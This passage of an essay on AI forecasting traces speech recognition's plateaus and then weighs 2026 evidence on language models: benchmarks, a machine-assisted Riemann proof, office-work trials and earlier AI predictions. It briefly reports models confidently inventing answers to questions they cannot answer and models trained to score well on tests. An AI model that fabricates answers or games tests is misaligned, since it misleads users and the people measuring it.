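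The evidence on harder problems supported Pierce. Church (2007) reports in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that Pierce accepted that programs could get 95 per cent of words right in favourable conditions, but noted that performance dropped drastically outside them. Even at 95 per cent, a program gets only 60 per cent of ten-word sentences completely right (0.95^10). Nobody could have measured the return on resources, because each group used its own words, speakers and recordings. Pierce's complaint that researchers did not build on one another's results resembles Lakatos's description of a degenerating programme.

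Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and, according to Furui, resumed it a few years later under Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did more damage than the ALPAC report. For the next decade or so, most American researchers either worked on small vocabularies of separately spoken words or stayed out of the field.

### DARPA's five-year programme

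In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started a speech programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, his advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years.

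In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled the details of the test at the start, and some of DARPA's managers concluded that the project had failed. DARPA dropped the planned second five years. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalled instead that the project officially succeeded because it "met its goals". He also thought a different Carnegie Mellon system, Dragon, was clearly the best. The result is little use as evidence about a barrier, because people who followed the work closely disagree about whether it succeeded and which system was best.

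The test was also much easier than the vocabulary suggests. Jelinek's group at IBM measured difficulty by perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H

where H is the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. A perplexity of 2 means that the program faces, on average, the equivalent of a choice between two equally likely words. Jelinek put the DARPA test language at about 2 and the artificial language his own group used at about 7. For a ten-word sentence, that is the difference between roughly 1,000 possibilities (2^10) and 282 million (7^10). Ordinary conversation allows far more, so a good score on the DARPA test was weak evidence that Harpy's methods would transfer.

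That year Raj Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, predicted that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years. It took longer, as *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) acknowledges, although the eventual systems cost much less.

### Hidden Markov models

Two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, built Dragon, which relied on statistics instead of hand-written rules. Jelinek's group at IBM was developing similar methods. IBM had entered the field in 1972 partly because it feared that customers would run out of uses for faster computers, and it expected speech recognition to need a lot of computing.

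The IBM program looked for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

where A is the recorded sound. IBM researchers later used the same formula for translation. To estimate P(A | W), the probability that those words would produce that sound, the program used a hidden Markov model. The model treats each word as a chain of states that correspond roughly to its sounds. Every hundredth of a second it either stays in the same state or moves on to the next, and in each state some sounds are more likely than others. If a speaker drags out a vowel, the model just stays in one state for longer. The states are "hidden" because the program observes only the sound and has to infer them.

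P(W) is the probability that somebody would say the words W. It can separate "two ships" from "too ships", which sound the same. This was a crude version of the guessing Pierce had described. He was right that a recogniser needs information about which words are likely, but it could get much of this by counting.

Jelinek's group estimated P(W) from how often each word followed the two before it. Many perfectly good three-word sequences never appear in the training text, and a program that gave them a probability of zero would get them wrong every time. The group therefore mixed three frequencies:

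P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

The first term uses the two previous words, the second uses only the last one, and the third uses neither. The weights λ add up to 1. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a word that has never followed the previous two, but follows the last one 2 per cent of the time and makes up 0.1 per cent of all text, has a probability of 0 + 0.006 + 0.0001 = 0.0061. Lakatos would have called this kind of fix progressive, because one formula deals with every missing sequence, including those nobody thought of.

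It also weakened a 1957 argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. He observed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English, and argued that any statistical model would therefore reject both on the same grounds. That is true of models based on raw counts, but Liberman notes that it is false of statistical models in general. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained one that gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one.

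Chomsky had a stronger objection, which he could prove. English allows one sentence inside another, as in "The man who said that [sentence] is arriving today", and the inner sentence can contain a third. Handling this is like matching brackets. Suppose a machine has 100 possible states and reads a string of opening brackets. The string could contain any number of brackets from 0 to 100, which makes 101 possibilities, so at least two of them, perhaps 40 and 73, must leave the machine in the same state. From then on it treats both strings identically, so it cannot require 40 closing brackets for one and 73 for the other. Adding states raises the limit but doesn't remove it, and a hidden Markov model has a fixed number of states.

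The theorem was correct and applied to the approach. But Church points out that real sentences with more than two or three levels of this kind are hard to find. A recogniser also only has to determine which words the speaker probably said, not whether the sentence is grammatical. Engineers who tried to handle the unusual long-distance cases tended to break more sentences than they fixed.

The Bakers' main obstacle was speed. A program they developed after joining IBM in 1975 took about an hour to recognise one sentence from a 1,000-word vocabulary. A sentence lasts perhaps four seconds, so the program had to become about 900 times faster to keep up with speech, which is almost ten doublings. If computers double in speed every two years, that takes about 20 years. In July 1997 the Bakers' company launched a dictation program for desktop computers with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The estimate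 comes close to that date partly by luck, because a desktop computer is not an IBM mainframe and the Bakers had also spent years simplifying their methods. But in the late 1970s they could have known that most of the remaining work was slow, routine improvement. Jelinek's group did forecast its progress. It promised IBM's managers a nearly real-time system by 1984, for 5,000 words read aloud with pauses between them, and delivered it.

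DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, and this time the managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Every group trained on the same recordings and took the same annual tests. A method that worked for one group soon spread to the others. Liberman credits the later gains to a very large number of small improvements, without any major breakthrough.

In *Speech recognition technology* (1995), Levinson argued against colleagues who believed that steady improvements would close the remaining gap between machine and human speech recognition. He thought the gap was much larger than they claimed and that closing it would take a revolution in thinking. Price's *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (1998) found remarkable progress over ten years, but reported that even a little noise or an unfamiliar vocabulary could severely reduce accuracy.

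### The plateau on conversational speech

People speak much less clearly in conversation than when dictating. The standard test of how well computers recognised conversational speech was Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on assigned topics. Cambridge University reached an error rate of 19.3 per cent on it in 2000, which *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) calls impressive for the time. By the mid-2000s the rate had settled at around 15 per cent.

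In *Rest in Peas* (2010), the writer Robert Fortner pronounced speech recognition dead. He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" and, like Pierce, argued that sound alone carries too little information. *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a blog post about his article, added that more data and computing power had made no difference. If that had been true, it would have been the evidence that raises the probability of a barrier from 59 to 85 per cent in the example above.

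A reader commenting on Econlib (2010) noticed that the Switchboard curve in Fortner's graph ended in 2002. A curve that stops a year after 2001 will look flat after 2001 whether or not there is a barrier, so its flatness is very weak evidence of one. The later figure of 15 per cent also meant about a fifth fewer errors than in 2000, so progress had slowed a great deal but had not stopped. According to Scientific American's *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough?*, the journalist Matt Thompson predicted in 2010 that automatic transcription would become "fast, free, and decent" in the near future.

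Thompson was right. Until about 2010, most recognisers used Gaussian mixtures (blends of bell curves) to estimate how likely each state of the hidden Markov model was to produce a given slice of sound. Researchers then replaced the mixtures with many-layered neural networks and kept the rest of the system. In 2011 a Microsoft team found that this change removed about a third of the errors on telephone conversations. Several groups soon reached error rates of 12 to 14 per cent on Switchboard with fairly simple systems, and IBM reached 8.0 per cent in 2015. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported 5.8 per cent for Microsoft's system, and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) reported 5.1 per cent.

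Whether machines matched people at transcribing speech depended on how carefully the people listened. IBM's 2015 paper put human error at about 4 per cent, which machines have not yet matched. Professional transcribers working in the usual way for Microsoft made 5.9 per cent errors, a rate machines reached in 2016. IBM then used several transcribers, let them listen more often, and got 5.1 per cent, which machines reached in 2017.

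Speech recognition systems still did worse on recordings unlike their training data. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), by IBM's researchers, found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training recordings. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft's 2016 system had an error rate of 11.0 per cent. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) gives the rate for Microsoft's transcribers as 11.3 per cent, but for IBM's transcribers as only 6.8 per cent. IBM's team called parity on these calls "a distant dream". More varied data helped a good deal. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a neural network trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, about 300 times as much as the largest Switchboard-style collection. Whisper was much better at transcribing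 recordings unlike its training data, and it did not use a hidden Markov model.

### What the signs would have shown

The table gives a reading of each sign at four dates, using only what people could have known then.

| Sign | 1969 | 1976 | 1990s | 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return on resources | Not measured | Faster computers would clearly help, little else measured | Good | Small on conversation |
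| Transfer to unrestricted speech | Poor | Little evidence, because the test was so narrow | Poor with noise or new vocabulary | Poor from dictation to conversation |
| Known obstruction | Pierce's argument, without a proof | Chomsky's theorem, which the target did not require anyone to overcome | Same as 1976 | Same as 1976, with Pierce's argument revived |
| Fixes that work beyond their own case | Rare | Hard to tell without agreed tests | Common | Common, but with smaller gains |
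| Remaining work | Insight | Disputed | Mostly grind, though Levinson disagreed | Disputed |

The signs looked worst in 1969 and were discouraging again in 2010, and both times the methods in use had in fact stalled. Nobody turned the hand-built recognisers of the 1960s into a general dictation machine or got near human accuracy on conversation with Gaussian mixtures. But IBM started its speech group only three years after Pierce's letter, and the Microsoft result came about a year after Fortner's article. Most forecasts are about a target, which somebody may reach by another approach even when the signs show that the current one has stalled.

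The most useful sign was whether fixes worked on new cases, but observers could check this only because DARPA's managers had paid for shared tests. Observers in 1976 had no such tests, so they could not check.

### Where the signs fail

Measuring the return on resources does not reveal a floor on an approach's error rate until performance gets close to it. Two approaches can both go from 40 per cent errors to 30 with one tenfold increase in resources, and to about 23 with the next, even if one has no floor and the other can never get below 10. Good returns therefore show only that any floor is probably still some way below the current error rate.

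Poor results can also improve quickly. Around 2015, *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, an essay republished by Nautilus, correctly noted that neural networks had brought much smaller gains in language than in speech and vision. In 2016, Google's switch to neural networks brought a large gain in translation.

The idea that ends a plateau may be an old one. In the early 1990s, Cohen, Franco and colleagues combined neural networks with hidden Markov models and improved accuracy, as they reported in *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*. The combination became dominant only around 2011, when researchers had far more computing power and recorded speech, and better ways to train networks with many layers. Someone who decided in 2005 that speech recognition needed a new insight would have been partly wrong, because much of what was missing was steady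 work on an idea that researchers had set aside.

Veterans of the field also misjudged the pace. In 2014 Huang and colleagues expected machines to take up to 40 years to recognise speech in everyday situations as well as people do. Two years later Microsoft claimed human parity on the Switchboard benchmark, although that was a narrower target.

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and that scientists may reasonably stay with it. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody can use Lakatos's criterion to decide when to give up. The objection is fair if the criterion is meant to settle that decision. It matters less to a funder, who can shrink a grant without cancelling it and keep a small group working on the unfashionable alternative.

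Observers also disagree about when a modified approach becomes a new one. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, describes forty years of steady improvement in statistical methods, starting at IBM in about 1972. On that view, learning from recordings was a single approach, neural networks were its latest version, and speech recognition was only delayed. Fortner was writing about the methods of the previous two decades, and if those are the approach, it stalled and something else replaced it. Both descriptions fit the same error rates. Two people betting in 2010 on whether the approach would reach human accuracy would first have had to agree on whether it included a system that kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures.

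## Whether language models face a barrier or a delay

A language model starts out as a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect these models to lead to human-level AI, but some of the field's most respected researchers disagree. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who trained the digit-reading network at Bell Labs, both said that language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Ten months later a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived.

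### Predicting words and predicting the world

LeCun thinks intelligence requires a world model, a program that predicts the results of a given action. A robot with a good one could compare several plans before moving its arm. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said this would take a new approach that learns from images, video and other noisy data. He called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS". He has a financial interest in the answer, since his new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion.

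In 2024 LeCun compared the data available to a model and to a child. A large language model had trained on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

That is more than 50 times as much, but the raw count exaggerates the difference. Most of what reaches the eyes repeats what arrived a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth grow up with ordinary intelligence.

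His other calculation concerns errors. If each word has a probability e of sending an answer off course for good, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

(1 − e)^n

If a language model gets an average of one word in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors, and a 10,000-word answer has a chance of about one in 22,000. This calculation assumes that the model cannot correct its mistakes.

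In 2022 LeCun also said that no language model, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains this. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) makes a milder version of the argument in its report on the future of AI research. The chapter on robots says that text leaves out the common sense readers share, and that an agent cannot learn how to act just by watching. But it adds that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and that there seems to be no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities.

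### Marcus on cases outside the training data

Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle new cases well only if they resemble the training data. In a 1998 experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it copied every digit except the last, which it gave as 0 because the connections to that output had only been trained to produce 0. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the input.

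On this view, more training data makes failures rarer, because fewer cases fall outside it, but doesn't remove their cause. The model would do well on most tests but make odd mistakes on unusual problems. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus quotes his own 2012 judgement that deep learning techniques "have no obvious ways of performing logical inferences". He adds that a recent review from Caltech and Stanford found many kinds of reasoning failure in current models.

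### The AAAI survey

Critics of language models often cite one result from a survey of researchers that the AAAI conducted for its report. According to the report, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield human-level AI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, 67 per cent of them from universities and 53 per cent from North America.

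The 76 per cent figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots, and 36 per cent answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which warns that this group was self-selected. If a third answered the questions on human-level AI, the 76 per cent would be about 120 people.

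The question was also about scaling up all current approaches, not only language models. A researcher who expected language models to succeed after one or two new ideas could have answered "very unlikely". The result is good evidence that many academics in early 2025 did not think more computing power and data would be enough, but it is little help in judging whether they expected a barrier for language models in any form.

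### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known experiment on the critics' side. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle and made them gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With N discs, the shortest solution takes

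2^N − 1

moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. The team compared ordinary language models with "reasoning" versions, which write out a long chain of working before they answer.

The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds solved none of the hardest puzzles. The reasoning models also wrote less working as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct method hardly helped.

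*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied within days, pointing out that the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with a boat for three. The models had therefore scored zero on puzzles that had no solution. It also attributed failures to limits on answer length and reported that models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for 15 discs. An AI, Claude Opus, did most of the writing, and its human co-author later described the reply as a joke that contained errors.

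The point about impossible puzzles was correct, but the one about answer length explains only part of the result. If each move takes about ten tokens (words or parts of words), a 64,000-token answer has room for the full solution to a 12-disc Tower of Hanoi, but accuracy had collapsed by ten discs. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the work later that summer. Once they removed the impossible cases, models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

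Accuracy can also collapse to zero without a sudden loss of ability. A player who gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will solve a seven-disc puzzle in 28 per cent of attempts and a ten-disc puzzle in about one in 29,000. Better accuracy per move would shift the collapse to larger puzzles. Apple's experiment therefore showed a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it could not show whether the weakness was permanent.

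### How the approach changed

Until 2024, companies improved language models mainly by making the first stage of training, called pretraining, larger. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the error a model makes when predicting text:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable connections and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Multiplying both by ten takes about a hundred times as much computing and roughly halves the part of the error above 1.69. The gains get smaller with each step, but this was true from the start and is not a sign of a barrier. The floor of 1.69 reflects how unpredictable text is, and nobody knows how well a human-level AI would need to predict it.

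Progress on unfamiliar problems was much slower than one might expect from the formula. In 2019 François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more expensive model, scored about 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on some of the public puzzles, scored 76 per cent.

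The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic checks of its own attempts, as AlphaProof had done. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, so the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each attempt's weight is its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure, and training changes the model's connections in proportion to these weights. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Pretraining therefore still matters, because the model needs some chance of succeeding before it can improve this way. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 tries, while one that solves it once in 20 has a 96 per cent chance.

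Writing out the working also removed a mathematical limit. A network that answers in a single pass can carry out only as many steps in sequence as its fixed number of layers allows. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this almost certainly rules out some simple tasks, such as tracking five objects through a long series of swaps. Like the earlier theorem about perceptrons, their proof covered only one version of the approach. They then showed that a network that writes down intermediate results and reads them back can, in principle, solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently.

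Companies then let models use tools and work for hours as agents, which act, look at the result and decide what to do next. *Position* (2026) presents agents as the way to keep making progress as the gains from larger single models shrink.

Whether the sceptics of 2024 were right therefore depends on what they doubted. Those who said that larger pretraining alone would not be enough have a good case, and the companies acted as though they agreed. Those who said that no system built around a language model could solve an unfamiliar problem by reasoning were wrong. Marcus can claim partial credit, since he long recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules, and a program that checks proofs is a set of explicit rules. But in these systems people wrote rules only for checking answers, not for finding them.

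### Test results in late 2026

An approach that has stalled should stop improving as its users add resources, but language models have kept improving on tests. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. On its release in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 97.6 per cent.

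Single tests stop being informative once models solve nearly everything in them, so Epoch also combines many into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and fits them so that the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because the tests overlap, the scale can continue upwards as new ones replace old ones.

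From September 2024 the best score rose by about 14 points a year. Epoch's brief of 11 November 2026 put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the record GPT-6 Astra had set about two months before. At the earlier rate, the score would have risen by a little over two points in that time. The exact gain is uncertain because Epoch revises its estimates. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* first gave GPT-6 Astra 166, three points below its later score.

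These figures measure progress per year, though, not per unit of resources. Companies have been spending much more each year and rarely publish how much computing a model took. The return on resources could be falling even as the index rises steadily, which would matter if investors stopped paying for the increases in spending. But the index has no plateau like the one speech recognition had reached in 2010.

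Performance on unfamiliar tasks has improved too. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, puts the player in small games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. MindStudio objects that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models in its comparison had none. This difference makes the improvement over those models look larger than it was, but it does not account for the model's results relative to people. The foundation has cautioned that a perfect score on the test would not prove general intelligence.

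Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar change on the strategy game Slay the Spire. The best models struggled to win at first, but six months later they won more than 90 per cent of games at the basic difficulty.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2014, Armstrong and his co-authors chose the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a goal that needs insight. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said researchers were fairly sure that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

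A member of staff at Anthropic asked its model Claude to try that summer. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the attempt failed but improved a related result, a lower bound on the proportion of the function's zeros that obey the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. In the same month, Schneier (2026) wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

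On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof that he and Claude had found. It took 17 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean.

LeCun's formula for accumulating errors implies that a model making one uncorrected mistake per million lines would get a proof of 17 million lines right about once in 24 million attempts. Claude could produce such a proof because Lean rejected faulty steps and Claude could try again. The formula is arithmetically sound, but it does not apply to a system that can find its own errors.

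In a letter reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he had the idea of combining two techniques that already worked in a simplified setting, and that he found the right setting for them. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credited Claude with suggesting how many times to repeat one step, a suggestion he expected to astonish other mathematicians.

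Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but thinks people have misread it. In his view, Claude could not have succeeded without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Claude also depended on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in biology or business. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

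He is right about the guidance, and the proof is weak evidence that a model could choose and direct such a project alone. His comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the same family of models also writes software and controls robots. His point about checking is the most important one for forecasting. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, and no program like Lean can check a wedding plan or a business strategy.

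The proof does refute a stronger claim, made by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021, that language models are "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences of words without any reference to meaning. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) uses the phrase as a joke. A system that only recombined familiar phrases would be very unlikely to contribute new steps to a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859.

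### Ordinary office work

Epoch's staff have provided some of the best evidence that test scores exaggerate what models can do at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons for the gap. People often design tests to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the test. Epoch instead gave six models 11 of its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as it would an employee's. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent.

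*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests in November. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

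Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent in that round and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points within weeks, which makes a barrier at the earlier level hard to defend. OpenAI's best score did not rise, even though GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI therefore improved its test scores without improving as much at this kind of work, much as Marcus would predict. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user wants.

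Consistency is another weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard and the attempts independent, this would mean 91 per cent accuracy on a single attempt (0.91^5 ≈ 0.62). That is useful for a first draft, but one error in every 11 answers would be unacceptable in an accountant's work.

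### Guessing

Models still invent answers to questions they cannot answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In its autumn 2026 tests, the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but 11 and 4 per cent for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

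Critics often describe this guessing as an unavoidable result of predicting text. The difference between 59 and 4 per cent suggests that it depends heavily on training. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests reward it. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

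p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so guessing pays only when p is above one half. Changing the scoring is routine work that needs no new idea. A low rate of guessing does not make a model knowledgeable, however, because a model that declines every difficult question would also get one.

### Learning on the job

A new employee is often slow for the first month and much better after six months. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so whatever it learns about a particular office has to go into the text it reads each time. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away and giving written notes to the next one.

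The space for such notes has grown. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's limit as 1,050,000 tokens, or roughly 800,000 words. A worker who read, heard and wrote 20,000 words a day would reach that limit in about two months. Models can also save notes in files and search them later. The games in ARC-AGI-3 show that a model can learn quickly within one session, but they do not test whether it improves at a job over half a year.

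This gap looks the most likely to need a new idea. Developers could update a model's connections after each day's work, but neural networks that learn this way tend to lose some of what they knew. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1980s. Better notes may be enough, in which case the remaining work is ordinary engineering.

### Hands and roads

After the Riemann proof, LeCun replied to Musk that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while cars with billions of hours of data still cannot drive everywhere. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes a reader's answer that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This fairly challenges the 20-hour figure, but it also implies that people gain something in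 those years that the cars lack.

Language models have recently become much better at controlling robots. The Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. It beat most systems built specifically for robots. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic also showed the model controlling real robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube. Anthropic says it never trained the model for some of the tasks it can do.

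The improvement carried over to untrained tasks, which should rarely happen if the approach faces a barrier. This also counts against LeCun's view that language models are a dead end for dealing with the physical world, though models like Fable learn from images as well as text, which is part of the way to what he recommends. But a simulated bench is far simpler than a kitchen, and a third of the simulated tests still failed.

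### What would settle the remaining claims

As of late 2026, there is little evidence of a general barrier to language models doing the work that people do on a computer. The models have learned unstated facts about the world, carried out long chains of reasoning and contributed to original mathematics, all of which critics had claimed they could not do. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines human-level AI as matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. That definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, where the critics' remaining claims are strongest.

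| Claim that still stands | Result that would count against it | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models improve mainly where a program can check the answer | Models meet Epoch's staff standard on most of its tasks, including planning research | Maths and coding scores keep rising for several generations while work scores stay flat |
| Models cannot learn a job as people do | A model in an unfamiliar job improves over six months as much as a new employee | Models with far more room for notes still repeat their early mistakes |
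| Models will remain too unreliable to work alone | A model is right on nearly every repeated attempt and declines when it does not know | Errors stop falling even when developers train specifically against them |
| Physical skill needs a different approach | A robot run by a language model learns household tasks with about as much practice as a child | A system built around a world model does better with less data and computing |

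Developers may also combine the two approaches by training a language model to predict the results of a robot's actions. LeCun could then credit any success to the world model, while his opponents could say that a language model had learned it.

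## Whether past misses justify discounting new forecasts

People who doubt new AI forecasts often argue that Simon, Minsky, Lenat and the carmakers all expected too much too soon, so anyone who now expects human-level AI within a few years is probably making the same mistake. Muehlhauser studied the early forecasts partly to find out whether this argument holds.

The record of forecasts about human-level AI would look too optimistic even if forecasters had no bias, because we can tell that a forecast was too early once its date passes, but can't tell that one was too late until human-level AI exists. Suppose that in 1970 a hundred people had each named a different year from 1971 to 2070. By the end of 2026, with no human-level AI, 56 of the forecasts would have proved too early and none too late. If it then arrived in 2030, 40 others would prove too late.

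### Ninety-five dated forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, searched the online literature for AI predictions made from 1950 to 2012. They found 257, of which 95 gave dates for human-level AI. When Armstrong and colleagues analysed these dates, they looked little better than random guesses. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. If the dates followed a bell curve centred on the true date, only about 30 per cent would fall within ten years of it. Experts disagreed with each other about as much as non-experts did, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

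More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Experts and non-experts both favoured this range, as did the forecasters whose dates had already passed. If each generation predicts that human-level AI is about 20 years away, the prediction is weak evidence of when it will arrive. Armstrong and his co-authors found no evidence for the popular suspicion that forecasters choose dates just early enough for AI to save them from death.

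Muehlhauser warns against reading much into such patterns, because the forecasters were not a varied group. In a related collection of 65 forecasts, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who met on the same mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together, these made up about 70 per cent of the collection. The searchers also worked for MIRI, which one of the futurists had co-founded, so they may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

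People who read each other's arguments don't supply independent evidence. If n opinions have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

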